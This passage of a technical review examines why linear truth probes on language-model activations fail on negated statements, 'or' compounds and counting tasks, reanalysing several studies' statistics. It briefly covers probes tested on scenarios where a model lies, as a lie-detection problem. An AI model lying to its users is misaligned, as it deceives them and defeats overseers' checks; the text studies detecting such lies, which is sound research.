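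Adding negated statements to the training data helped less than Levinstein and Herrmann had expected. The probes they tested on negated facts had been trained on the affirmative version of every fact and on 550 negated statements about companies, but still reached only 53% to 60% accuracy. However, the training data also contained about 16,000 affirmative statements, so only 3% of it was negated. In the two-component model described earlier, a difference-of-means probe can need about 30% negated statements before it stops inverting. That calculation doesn't apply directly to neural networks, but accuracy on negated facts rose by 12 to 23 percentage points with even this small addition. The lack of negated training data was probably a large part of the problem.

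The contrast-consistent search probes often just learned to detect negation. Their losses were very low, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At layer 56, the average score was 0.99 for affirmative statements and 0.01 for negated ones, although only about half of each were true. At layer 52, the averages were 0.39 and 0.60, so the probe had found some other way to reach a low loss, and its accuracy was 50.2%.

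Subtracting each group's average activation largely prevents a linear probe from detecting negation, because the average of $w\cdot x+b$ is then $b$ in both groups. But Levinstein and Herrmann's published figures come from a neural network with 100 hidden neurons, which can use other differences between the groups, such as which activation components vary together. They say the other versions they tried did no better. The failure isn't a general property of the method, however, because Marks and Tegmark ran a linear version on city statements and their negations in Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, and it generalized about as well as probes trained with labels.

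Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in the training data. They compared the probes to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and so labels a cow on sand as a camel. They expected more negated examples to produce better probes, but doubted that any training set could rule out every property that coincides with truth. They consider it an open empirical question whether language models have beliefs.

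### Axes that rotate from layer to layer

Before testing any probes, Marks and Tegmark looked at how models arrange true and false statements. They recorded activations at each statement's full stop, without asking the model whether the statement was true, and subtracted each dataset's average. They plotted the results along the two directions of greatest variation. In the larger models, true and false statements of one type formed two clusters, and the direction from one cluster to the other is that dataset's separating axis.

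In early layers of Llama-2-13B, the axis for city statements and the axis for negated city statements pointed in opposite directions. By about layer 12 they were at right angles, and in later layers they pointed the same way. A difference-of-means probe trained on the affirmative statements should therefore mistake true negated statements for false ones, and vice versa, in early layers, but transfer to negated statements in later layers.

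They propose that the model first represents something like the "close association" between a city and its country, which puts the two axes in opposite directions. Later layers then compute a more abstract feature that correlates with truth in both kinds of statement. The axes would be at right angles where the two features are equally strong.

Number comparisons showed a similar pattern, but association explains it less well. The axes for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were opposite in Llama-2-13B and had a common direction in Llama-2-70B. "Sixty-one" and "fifty-two" are not obviously more associated in one order than in the other. A more natural explanation is that Llama-2-13B represents whether the first number is larger, which is the case in true "larger" statements and false "smaller" ones. This would require comparing the two numbers, so at least here, the feature that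 reverses between the two kinds of statement is probably more than an association between words.

Two axes can also look aligned in a plot even when a probe doesn't transfer well. In Llama-2-70B, a probe trained on "larger" statements did little better than chance on "smaller" ones.

If association distorts probes trained on affirmative statements, adding negated statements to the training data should reduce the distortion. Marks and Tegmark compared probes trained on city statements alone with probes trained on city statements and their negations. The probes trained on both had higher average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because they did better on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. Training on negated city statements therefore helped with another topic, whereas in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment, training on negated statements about companies gave only limited help with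 negated facts. One likely reason is that Marks and Tegmark paired each city dataset with its negations, so affirmative and negated statements had similar weight.

Training on "larger" and "smaller" statements together also improved the average, although neither kind contains "not". This suggests that training on opposites does more than expose the probe to a particular word.

### Splitting truth into two directions

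Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed a geometric explanation for why probes fail on negated statements in *Truth is Universal*, presented at NeurIPS in December 2024. They argued that models represent truth in a two-dimensional subspace spanned by the general and polarity-sensitive directions, and that the polarity-sensitive direction misleads probes trained only on affirmative statements. They called this structure universal because they found it in models from several families, including Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B.

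They also designed a probe to avoid the problem, called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It needs labeled statements of both polarities. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the procedure as an algorithm:

1. Subtract the average activation from every activation, giving a matrix $\bar X$ with one row per statement.
2. Let $y$ contain $1$ for each true statement and $-1$ for each false one, and find the truth direction by least squares: $\theta_t=(\bar X^\top\bar X)^{-1}\bar X^\top y$.
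3. Use logistic regression to find a direction $\theta_p$ that predicts whether a statement is affirmative or negated.
4. Project each activation onto the two directions to get a truth score $s_t$ and a polarity score $s_p$, and combine them as $\sigma(\alpha s_t+\gamma s_p+\beta)$.

If affirmative and negated statements are equally common in training, the polarity-sensitive component cancels out in step 2, so $\theta_t$ should depend mainly on the general direction. Unlike the polarity-sensitive direction, the direction in step 3 only detects whether a sentence is negated and doesn't separate true from false. In the final score, it sets different thresholds for affirmative and negated statements, which helps if, for example, all negated statements have somewhat lower truth scores than affirmative ones. It can't reverse the probe's output when "not" appears, because the formula is still a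 weighted sum.

The probe labeled simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Bürger and colleagues also tested it on 52 scenarios in which a model lies after some preliminary context, and it was 93.8% ± 1.5% accurate. An earlier summary of the work reported 95% ± 2% for such scenarios, compared with 79% ± 8% for ordinary logistic regression and 73% ± 12% for contrast-consistent search. The scenarios are a demanding test of whether the probe generalizes, but they don't specifically test negation.

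Bürger later worked on the role-play study by von Klinski and colleagues, which used 8,916 responses from three models. Probes failed particularly often when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. The study's conclusion that current probes are "far from reliable" is much more cautious than the 2024 paper's.

In an online discussion of the 2024 paper, Kretschmar asked whether the general direction is an elementary feature of the model or a combination of other features. For example, it could partly consist of the exclusive-or of "true" and "in French". In English training data, this exclusive-or separates true statements from false ones as well as truth does. If it made up most of the direction, the probe would invert on French text, for the same reason that a probe trained on affirmative statements can invert on negated ones.

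Bürger and colleagues couldn't exclude this possibility, because nobody can test every kind of change in the input. Their evidence against it was that the direction still worked on new topics, new types of statement, the lying scenarios, and sentences that ended in an exclamation mark instead of a full stop. These results make it less likely that the direction depends heavily on the features that changed, but they can't rule out dependence on features that stayed the same. Bürger and colleagues accepted in the reply that more tests were needed and that elementary features might not exist at all. For detecting lies, knowing which changes break the probe is more useful than knowing whether the direction is elementary.

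### Is the model or the probe at fault?

Bao and colleagues disputed Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis. They suggested that probes fail on negated statements mainly when the model itself doesn't represent truth consistently, in which case a better probe wouldn't help. To test this, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on the negations of those statements. The probes were logistic regression, difference of means, a linear support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between true and false statements) and a small neural network. They did this for six topics and eight models, reading one layer of each model, and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5.

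| Model | Layer | Successful topics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B / Chat version | 12 / 13 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B / Chat version | 13 / 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B / Instruct version | 12 / 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 33 | 6 of 6 |

Probes succeeded more often on more capable models. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onward, the four kinds of probe performed almost equally well. This supports the view that the choice of probe, at least among these four, matters less than what the model represents.

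The criterion for success is very weak, however. An AUROC of 0.51 counts as a success and 0.49 as a failure, though neither probe is any use. With 177 true and 177 false statements, an uninformative probe's AUROC would typically be within about 0.03 of 0.5, and would exceed 0.5 half the time. If the six topics were independent, uninformative probes would succeed on at least four of them about a third of the time:

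$$\frac{\binom64+\binom65+\binom66}{2^6}=\frac{22}{64}\approx0.34.$$

Four successes out of six are therefore hardly evidence of transfer. Zero successes and six successes would each happen by chance only once in 64 tries, so the contrast between the weakest and strongest models is more convincing. But even six successes mean only that the probes ranked true negated statements above false ones somewhat more often than not. The count also treats a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one the same as a probe that guesses, although such a reversed ranking would mean that the activations separate true from false very well.

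The choice of layer is another weakness. Bao and colleagues picked the layer where true and false statements lay furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In Llama-2-7B, this separation had a clear peak only for the Spanish vocabulary statements, so the data gave little reason to prefer layer 12 for the other topics. Llama-2-7B was the model that failed on every topic, but its best layer was also the least certain, and a later layer might have given a different result.

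### Following the probes through the layers

Poulis and colleagues trained linear probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on negated ones. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. But on negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and they transferred well only from the middle layers on.

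This matches the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw in Llama-2-13B. It also fits the shares of truth-related variance given earlier, where the polarity-sensitive direction dominated at layer 7, the two directions had equal shares at layer 12, and the general direction had the larger share after that.

Poulis and colleagues say that the 2024 study by Bürger and colleagues also found its two-dimensional structure at layer 12. They argue that this structure is a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth. This seems right, but it doesn't contradict the main finding of Bürger and colleagues, who claimed that the structure exists in many models and didn't show that it persists through all layers. The two-dimensional description works at every layer if the strengths of the two components can change.

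The same result helps explain why Bao and colleagues found four successes out of six for both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers read activations from layers 12 and 13, where the two components are about equally strong, so small differences between topics could push the AUROC above or below 0.5.

The early probes must have captured something like the truth of the underlying claim or the association between city and country, either of which would cause the inversion when "not" appears. Poulis and colleagues describe the probes as mainly capturing sentence polarity, but this can't be literally true. All the training statements were affirmative, so a probe that detected only polarity would have scored at chance on them, and these probes were nearly perfect.

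Probes trained and tested on negated statements alone also did very well from early layers. Such a probe can classify the underlying claim as true or false and reverse the answer, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model has already processed the "not" by then. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a similar case in which a person's uncle is always wrong about stock prices. The person can make excellent forecasts by predicting the opposite of what the uncle says, but the forecasts don't represent what the uncle believes. A probe's accuracy on negated statements is therefore informative only if the same probe, without refitting, was also accurate on affirmative ones.

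Do these results settle the dispute? They do show that one failure at one layer is poor evidence about a model, since the same method inverts at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and transfers in later layers. They don't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's original result, which came from the last nine layers of a 60-layer model. If LLaMA-30b behaved like the newer models, transfer should have been good there. The older model may never have developed a strong general direction, but other differences could also be responsible:

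- Their statements were more varied than the city sentences, and Marks and Tegmark describe such data as confusing.
- Their probes were neural networks, which may pick up more peculiarities of the training topics than linear probes do.
- They read the last word and not the full stop. Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the last word sometimes cluster by the word itself, for example by whether it is "China".

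Linear probes on all 60 layers, with the original datasets, would help to distinguish these explanations.

Vicidomini used only affirmative statements to choose layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, about halfway through the model. This is a reasonable way to choose a layer, but it can lead to failure. At this layer, as described earlier, the probe trained on affirmative statements inverted on negated ones. Yet the general direction, which he estimated from both polarities, reached an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements about facts not used to estimate it. So the model represented the truth of negated statements at this layer, but the right direction couldn't be found from affirmative training data.

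The model's strongest truth-related component reverses under negation, and the training data does not lead the probe to ignore that component. It therefore makes little sense in this case to attribute the failure to the model or the probe alone.

Poulis and colleagues found that instructing the model to judge whether a statement is correct substantially changed the probes' directions and could improve their transfer between factual tasks. Most of the other studies in this section gave the model only the statement, so their results may understate how well models handle negation when asked to judge a claim.

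### Replacing "not" with a meaningless marker

A probe could respond to an additional word without using anything the model has computed from its meaning. One way to check is to replace "not" with a meaningless string. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) did this in 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, using the labels "harmful" and "safe" instead of true and false. A typical harmful statement says that some group of people is inferior, and its safe counterpart says that the group is not inferior. In the control version, "ttt" replaces "not".

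"Not" appeared in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so detecting the word alone would have been almost useless for telling them apart. Sadiekh and colleagues added "Yes" or "No" to each statement and trained linear probes with contrast-consistent search. One of their measures, the contradiction index, estimates how often a probe accepts both statements in a pair or rejects both. With $p$ for the probe's score, and $s$ and $h$ for the safe and harmful statements, it is

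$$\text{CI}=p(s,\text{Yes})\,p(h,\text{Yes})+p(s,\text{No})\,p(h,\text{No}).$$

If the probe gives "Yes" a score of 0.92 and "No" 0.08 after the safe statement, and "Yes" 0.14 and "No" 0.86 after the harmful one, the index is about 0.20. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything has an index of 0.5, and one that scores "Yes" above "No" after both statements can have an index close to 1.

In the larger models, replacing "not" with "ttt" changed the index by an average of 0.32. The index differed by just 0.07 between pairs built only by negation and a mixed set that also included freely rephrased pairs. The substitution worsened scores in models that had separated harmful from safe statements well, but not in those that had separated them poorly. Other meaningless strings gave similar results, more consistently in larger models.

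If the probes had only detected an extra token, "ttt" should have worked as well as "not", provided that Sadiekh and colleagues trained new probes on the "ttt" sentences, as their description suggests. The drop is therefore good evidence that the probes relied on something the models compute from "not" in particular, but it doesn't show what that is. A probe for whether a statement is socially acceptable would show the same drop, because adding "not" to an offensive claim that a group is inferior makes it inoffensive.

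The comparison also covers only models whose probes reached 62.5% accuracy in at least part of the network. This is a low bar, and in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, only 19% of layers met it on the two sets with real negation. Applying the control to factual statements would reveal more about truth. "Paris is not in Australia" is true, while a reader who ignores the meaningless string in "Paris is ttt in Australia" would probably judge that sentence false. A probe that tracks truth should therefore separate the two, even though their wording is almost identical.

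### Negated answers to medical questions

Most evidence about "not" comes from short, artificial sentences. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, provide some from more realistic text. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles, from textbook prose to casual speech. They asked four models whether each answer was correct and trained logistic regression probes on activations at the end of the question. The average AUROC was 0.775 on textbook prose and about 0.1 lower in the other styles.

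They inspected the probes' most confident errors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by hand. In one recurring pattern, the probe rejected correct answers containing an explicit negation. For example, it gave a score of 0.000 to the correct statement that the drug bromocriptine "is not likely to be the causative agent". This pattern accounted for 7 of the 32 errors in their table, most of them in textbook prose and clinical notes.

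Mishra and colleagues overstate their result when they say it replicates the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found. They don't report how many correct answers contained a negation or how many of those the probe accepted, so 7 errors could be more or fewer than we'd expect. The extreme score in the example isn't very informative either, because the probe's scores were badly calibrated. In another case, it gave 1.000 to the wrong answer and 0.003 to the right one. The bromocriptine sentence also combines "not" with "likely", so it is a judgment about probability rather than a plain denial.

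The pattern is still worth checking, because the probe read layer 29 of 32 and the prompt explicitly asked whether the answer was correct. Inversion in the early layers can't explain errors that late in the model. A more plausible cause is the training data, if most correct answers in it were affirmative. Mishra and colleagues recommend training on a balance of affirmative and negated correct answers, and suggest testing whether a separate polarity direction would remove the errors. Either test would require pairs of medical answers that differ only in the "not", to separate the effect of negation from the difficulty of the question.

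## Probe experiments on "and", "or" and counting

Probes trained on single claims usually work on statements joined with "and". They tend to do worse on statements joined with "or", and nobody has established why. The shortcuts described earlier, counting true clauses and reading only the last clause, don't explain the difference, because each works equally well for both connectives.

### Transfer from atomic to compound statements

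Marks and Tegmark joined pairs of city statements with the templates "It is the case both that … and that …" and "It is the case either that … or that …", making 1,500 statements of each kind. In their main transfer experiments, they trained probes on city statements, number comparisons, or ordinary text with likely and unlikely endings, and used the compounds only for testing. The probes therefore could not have learned from the training data to give statements with "or" a higher score.

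Probes trained on compound statements label them accurately. According to *How well do truth probes generalise*, an online write-up that extends this work, Marks and Tegmark reported over 97% accuracy on each of their datasets when the probe was trained on that dataset. The activations therefore contain the information a probe needs to label "or" statements, and the difficulty is in transferring a probe from one dataset to another.

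The write-up covers about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, trained with eight methods on 18 datasets at 10 layers. It compares each probe's accuracy on a new dataset with the accuracy achievable by training on that dataset directly. From layer 13 on, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of that accuracy. The "and" and "or" sets behaved very differently. In a comment on the write-up, Marks said he was surprised by how well the "and" set generalized. He could only guess that conjunctions might help a probe narrow in on truth rather than correct recall of a fact. The "or" results didn't surprise him. He wrote that the set had "never empirically played well with the other datasets" and that he didn't really know why.

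Poulis and colleagues tested "and" but not "or". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on atomic city statements transferred well to conjunctions at layer 25, and the pattern held in a smaller Llama model and two Gemma models. The truth of a conjunction also seems to be a prominent feature, since the direction of a probe trained on conjunctions accounted for 29% of the variation in their activations at layer 25, compared with 17% for atomic statements.

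Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, using all their atomic statements, affirmative and negated, then tested the probes on compounds that joined the same facts with "and" or "or". Every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic, for both connectives. The scores were notably higher for "and" on three of the six topics: animal classes, symbols of chemical elements, and Spanish vocabulary. Bao and colleagues suggest that the truth of "or" statements may be harder for the model to interpret.

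An AUROC above 0.5 is a very weak test here, since a probe that ignored the first clause would reach 0.79 on sets with Marks and Tegmark's proportions. The difference between "and" and "or" is more interesting, but any explanation must account for the topics where it is small. City statements, which Marks and Tegmark found so difficult, aren't among the three topics with a notable gap. The newer model may handle "or" better, or the negated statements in the training data may have produced a better direction.

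The compound statements came from a collection that Bürger and colleagues curated for their 2024 paper. They say their general truth direction transfers "reasonably well" to kinds of statement it wasn't trained on.

### How much an exclusive reading can explain

The model may treat "A or B" as "one but not both". A probe that correctly tracks the model's interpretation could then be marked wrong by the truth table when both clauses are true. The size of this effect depends on how many statements have two true clauses. In Marks and Tegmark's "or" set, such statements make up only 8.6% of all statements and 17.2% of the true ones.

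Suppose a probe follows the exclusive reading perfectly. It gives a high score to the other 82.8% of true statements, and it gives statements with two true clauses the same low score as false ones. Its AUROC against the standard labels is

$$0.828+\tfrac12(0.172)\approx0.914.$$

A probe that was perfect except for treating "or" as exclusive would have an accuracy of 91.4% on this set. Even if it scored the statements with two true clauses below every false one, its AUROC would still be 0.828. If a probe's AUROC on "or" is much lower than that, an exclusive reading can't be the only cause.

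If a share $s$ of the true "or" statements have two true clauses, a probe that perfectly tracks exclusive "or" can reach an AUROC of only $1-s/2$. If the three combinations of clause truth values that make an "or" statement true are equally common, $s$ is one third and the ceiling is 0.83.

### Contrast-consistent search on compound answers

The exclusive reading has been a leading explanation since a researcher tested contrast-consistent search on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question comes with several correct and incorrect answers. The researcher joined two answers to the same question, asked the model whether the correct answer would be "both" the first and the second, and appended "True" or "False" to make a contrast pair. The researcher built the "or" items the same way. There were about 1,600 items of each kind, half of them true.

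The table gives the accuracy of contrast-consistent probes trained on single answers and of random probes. The last column gives the accuracy of logistic regression trained on labeled data of the same kind as the test items.

| Test items | Llama 2 70B | Random, Llama 2 | Llama 3 70B | Random, Llama 3 | With labels, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 75.9% | 60.2% | 75.9% | 65.4% | 97.7% |
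| "And" | 74.8% | 58.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% | 97.2% |
| "Or" | 63.8% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 55.1% | 96.9% |

Random probes score above 50%, probably because contrast-consistent search doesn't identify which group is true, so accuracy is calculated using whichever labeling gives the higher score. This makes random probes a fairer baseline than 50%. In Llama 3, trained probes were about 18 percentage points more accurate than random probes on "and" but only 6 points more accurate on "or", which is roughly the spread among the random probes (±5.3 points).

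The researcher suggested that "or" did badly because some items were read inclusively and others exclusively. We can estimate how many items this would have to affect. Suppose the probe is right 75% of the time about an exclusive reading, and a share $d$ of all "or" items join two correct answers. On those items, being right about the exclusive reading means being wrong by the label, so the accuracy is

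$$0.75(1-d)+0.25d=0.75-0.5d.$$

To bring this down to 61%, $d$ has to be 28%, so more than half of the true "or" items would need two correct answers. If the three true combinations were equally common, $d$ would be one sixth and the accuracy 67%. With Marks and Tegmark's proportions, the accuracy would be 71%. An exclusive reading could explain a good part of the drop, but it explains all of it only if the dataset contains an unusually large number of items with two correct answers.

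The wording makes an exclusive reading of "or" more likely here than in the city statements, because asking whether "the correct answer" is one thing or another suggests that only one answer is correct.

More surprisingly, probes trained on "or" items in Llama 3 reached 74.1% on single answers and 75.6% on "and", but only 60.0% on "or" itself. These probes evidently found as good a direction as any other, so the problem must be in how "or" items score along it. Since the two members of each pair differ only in the appended "True" or "False", the probe may be measuring whether that word matches the model's own answer. If so, the model's answers on "or" items often disagreed with the labels. Prompting the model for its answers and comparing them with the probe's would test this.

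The 97% accuracy of logistic regression might seem to contradict this interpretation, but a weighted sum can compute "or" from the clauses. The supervised probe could do so if the model represented only whether each answer was correct. (Some of the 97% may also be memorization, if the same questions appeared in both the training and the test data.)

The two models differ mainly in how well probes transfer in the opposite direction, from "and" items to single answers. A probe trained on "and" items scored 60.5% on single answers in Llama 2, about the same as a random probe, and 74.3% in Llama 3. This fits Bao and colleagues' finding that, for negation, transfer was better in more capable models. However, the Llama 3 figures come from only six runs per condition.

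The researcher also proposed adding compounds to the training loss. With $p$ for the probe's score, the new terms would be

$$L_{\text{and}}=\big[p(A\wedge B)-p(A)\,p(B)\big]^2,$$

$$L_{\text{or}}=\big[p(A\vee B)-p(A)-p(B)+p(A)\,p(B)\big]^2.$$

These terms would penalize a probe that only counts true clauses. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the "and" term requires a score of 0 for "A and B", and the "or" term requires a score of 1 for "A or B". A counting probe gives both statements the same score, so its total loss is at least 0.5. Burns and colleagues had suggested that conjunctions could show which group of statements is the true one. The "and" term would do this, because an inverted probe gives a false conjunction with one true clause a score of 1, while the product of its clause scores is 0.

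Multiplying $p(A)$ by $p(B)$ assumes that the clauses are independent, but two answers to the same question often aren't. If they are paraphrases and the model gives each a 50% chance, "both are correct" also has a 50% chance, but the formula gives 25%. Training the probe on both "and" and "or" statements would also let it learn to score "or" statements higher, so its success would be weaker evidence about the model.

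### Other explanations for the gap

A model might mainly represent whether anything in the sentence is false. A probe that reads this signal is perfect on "and", because a conjunction is false exactly when it contains a false clause. But 82.8% of the true statements in Marks and Tegmark's "or" set also contain a false clause, and they would score the same as the false statements. The AUROC on "or" would be

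$$0.172+\tfrac12(0.828)\approx0.586.$$

This explanation also applies to training. If the signal is 1 when every clause is true and 0 otherwise, its average differs by 1 between true and false conjunctions, but by only 0.17 between true and false disjunctions. A difference-of-means probe trained on the "or" set would therefore give the signal little weight and pick up more of whatever else differs between the two groups. That would make "and" a good training set and "or" a bad one, which matches Marks's experience. The explanation also roughly fits the results on TruthfulQA answers. If two thirds of the true "or" items contain a wrong answer, the expected accuracy is 58%, compared with 61% and 64% in the two models.

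In a milder version, the probe does add up the clauses, but the scores of false clauses are assumed to vary more than those of true ones. This seems plausible, because some wrong answers are near misses and others are absurd. Suppose true clauses score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, and false clauses score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, Marks and Tegmark's proportions give an AUROC of about 0.96 on "and" and 0.89 on "or". "Or" does worse because its hard comparisons involve more false clauses. The spread among false clauses could easily differ between topics, which might explain why Bao and colleagues saw a notable gap on only three of six topics.

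Part of the gap could also come from the threshold. A probe trained on atomic statements puts its threshold halfway between true and false claims. If it scores a compound by adding up how far each clause lies from that threshold, a mixed case, with one true and one false clause, lands exactly on it. If the scores then shift slightly downward, the probe labels every mixed case false. With Marks and Tegmark's proportions, accuracy would be 100% on "and" and 58.6% on "or", although the AUROC would be 1.0 for both. This matters for their results because they measured accuracy, and they noted in an early version of their paper that many of their training sets didn't determine the best threshold.

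But a shifted threshold can't be the whole explanation. Bao and colleagues measured AUROC, which such a shift wouldn't affect. *How well do truth probes generalise* used the best threshold for each compound set, and the two sets still behaved differently. In the TruthfulQA experiment, the decision rule compared the "True" and "False" versions of each item, so a shift that affected both equally would mostly cancel out.

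Another possible explanation is the ignorance inference, the suggestion that the speaker doesn't know which clause is true. Lowering every "or" statement's score by the same amount wouldn't change the AUROC. But if the probe tracks what a sensible speaker would assert, true "or" statements about settled facts could score almost as badly as false ones, and the AUROC could fall toward 0.5. This could lower the AUROC far more than an exclusive reading would, because the inference applies to every true statement in the set. However, results for "or" were also poor on the TruthfulQA items, which were questions. Someone who asks whether the answer is A or B isn't claiming anything that would be odd for a knowledgeable speaker to say.

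Finally, the rarity of the phrase "It is the case either that" explains little of the gap, because "It is the case both that" is also rare and the gap also appears with the wording of the TruthfulQA items. People probably join two well-known facts with "or" less often than with "and", but this is hard to separate from the ignorance inference, since people avoid the "or" version so as not to mislead.

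These explanations predict different scores for the three kinds of "or" statement. The AUROCs below assume Marks and Tegmark's proportions and, except in the row on variable scores, no noise.

| Explanation | Both clauses true | One true | Both false | AUROC on "and" | AUROC on "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive reading | low | high | low | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Any false clause lowers the score | high | low | low | 1.00 | 0.59 |
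| False clauses have more variable scores | high | middle | low | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Shifted threshold | high | middle | low | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only sensible assertions score high | low | low | low | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Average scores for each of the three groups would largely settle the question. A single AUROC for the whole "or" set can't, because with some noise a middling value is compatible with several rows. So far, an exclusive reading of "or" seems to explain a small part of the results for city statements and possibly a larger part for TruthfulQA. A signal that responds to any false clause fits the results best, but nobody has tested this directly.

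The same lack of detail limits what we can conclude from the good results on "and", since the clause-counting shortcut could also produce them. Ruling out the shortcut would require testing mixed cases with both connectives against a common threshold, but these experiments scored each connective's set separately.

### Counting cities

Poulis and colleagues extended their city statements to counts, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." With only two cities listed, this is equivalent to a conjunction, because it is true only if both are in France. Probes trained on such statements were almost perfect. A harder version listed five cities, and the hardest gave six cities and two countries, with a separate count for each country.

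A probe trained on the two-city counts had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city counts, while one trained on the five-city counts reached 0.82. So the activations contained a good deal of information about whether the longer statements were true, but mostly not along the direction that worked for two cities.

To find the list length at which performance drops, Poulis and colleagues also trained and tested probes on lists of three and four cities. Performance dropped at three cities, and further cities made little difference. They conclude that the model can judge a two-city list by checking both cities but has to count for longer lists. They acknowledge sentence length as a possible confounder, since longer lists make longer sentences. But one extra city name adds little length, so length alone is unlikely to explain a sudden drop at three.

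Three is also the length at which adding up the clauses stops working:

| Cities in France | "Exactly 2" of two | "Exactly 2" of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false |
| 1 | false | false |
| 2 | true | true |
| 3 | – | false |

For two cities, a probe can put a threshold between one and two. For three cities, the true case lies between false ones, as with exclusive-or, so no single threshold works. The five-city statements also vary the stated number, and a statement is true when that number equals the actual count. A weighted sum of the two numbers can't detect this match, and its AUROC is 0.5 if both numbers are spread symmetrically around the same middle value. The probe reached 0.82, so the model must have compared the numbers to some extent.

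The drop has two possible explanations. The model may struggle to count, or it may count well but not clearly represent whether the count matches the stated number. The arithmetic tasks in the same study favor the first explanation. Judging "37 + 15 = 52" also requires checking whether two numbers match, and at layer 25 a probe could separate true from false equations of this kind. Performance fell sharply with two or three operations, where the model has to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

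Replacing "exactly" with "at least" would be a more direct test. "At least 2 of the following cities are in France" is true whenever the count is two or more, so adding up the clauses is enough, however long the list is. If probes still failed with three cities, they probably couldn't read the individual claims from the final activation well enough to add them up.

Two tasks may share a truth direction even if probes transfer poorly between them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models contain truth directions of different generality, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work in a single domain. It reports that training on several domains together can recover a general direction even when probes trained on one domain fail on another. Similarly, a probe trained on affirmative statements can classify negated ones backwards even though a general direction exists.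 Training on two-city and five-city counts together might therefore find a direction they share. But the probe could also just combine two unrelated directions, so success on both counts would be weak evidence of a shared direction unless the probe also worked on a third task.

### Conditionals, "neither" and longer compounds

None of these experiments includes statements with "if" or "neither", or compounds with three or more full clauses. The lists of cities come closest to such compounds, since each city adds a claim. The researcher who ran the TruthfulQA experiment named three-clause compounds as future work.

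"Neither" would be particularly informative. A probe that counts true clauses looks perfect on "and" and "or", but with the negation in "neither" or "not both" it would give true statements lower scores than false ones and have an AUROC of 0.

### Asking the model for a verdict

In most of these experiments, the model received a bare statement, and nothing in the prompt called for evaluating it. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt consisting of "Is the following correct?", the statement, and "Answer:". They read the activation at the last token, which was the full stop for the bare statement and the colon for the question.

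The two prompts produced very different truth directions, which were almost at right angles for atomic, negated and "and" statements. Differently worded questions about correctness produced very similar directions. Probes trained on bare statements also transferred unreliably to the same statements when the prompt asked whether they were correct. Performance dropped sharply at particular layers for atomic and negated statements, and by a large amount across all layers for the counting tasks.

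Several control prompts help to explain the change:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stop in place of the colon after "Answer" | Directions stayed close to those with the colon |
| Question kept, "Answer:" removed | Directions stayed close to those for bare statements |
| Question replaced by "Read the following sentence." | Directions changed less, and transfer looked as it did for bare statements |
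| Question replaced by four unrelated words | Directions changed less, and transfer looked as it did for bare statements |

The last token and the extra words therefore matter little on their own. The full effect requires both a question about correctness and a place for the answer. This is probably because the model has to prepare its reply once it reaches "Answer", so the activation there contains the coming "yes" or "no". At the end of a bare statement, the model only needs to predict how the text continues.

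The question also improved some kinds of transfer. For probes trained on equations with one operation, it raised the average AUROC on atomic, negated and "and" statements from 0.96 to 1.0. Probes trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly without a question but reached 0.96 with one. In the Gemma models, the improvement was clearer for probes trained on counting tasks. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor with every prompt, and asking for a verdict sometimes made probes less accurate on their own task.

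A probe may transfer better when the prompt asks a question even if it hasn't found a general representation of truth. The model's representations of an equation and a statement about Paris may have little in common until it has to answer "yes" or "no" to both. A probe that reads the prepared answer would then transfer well between them, but it would add little to what the answer already shows, and it might fail when the model is lying.

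Adding a question to the prompt is still a useful control for "or", because a model that doesn't evaluate the truth of a bare statement might do so correctly when asked. The TruthfulQA prompts did ask "true or false?", and probes still did much worse on "or" than on "and", so the lack of a question can't explain the weakness on "or" in that experiment.

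## Experiments that set truth against plausibility

Testing whether a probe transfers between connectives is one way to separate truth from surface plausibility. Researchers have also measured how probable each statement is, trained probes on probability itself, reworded statements in unfamiliar ways, and used statements about invented places. These experiments show that text probability doesn't fully explain the results of truth probes, but association and common belief are harder to rule out.

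### Probable text and true text

Marks and Tegmark calculated the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to its text. The correlation was high for affirmative statements and negative for their negations.

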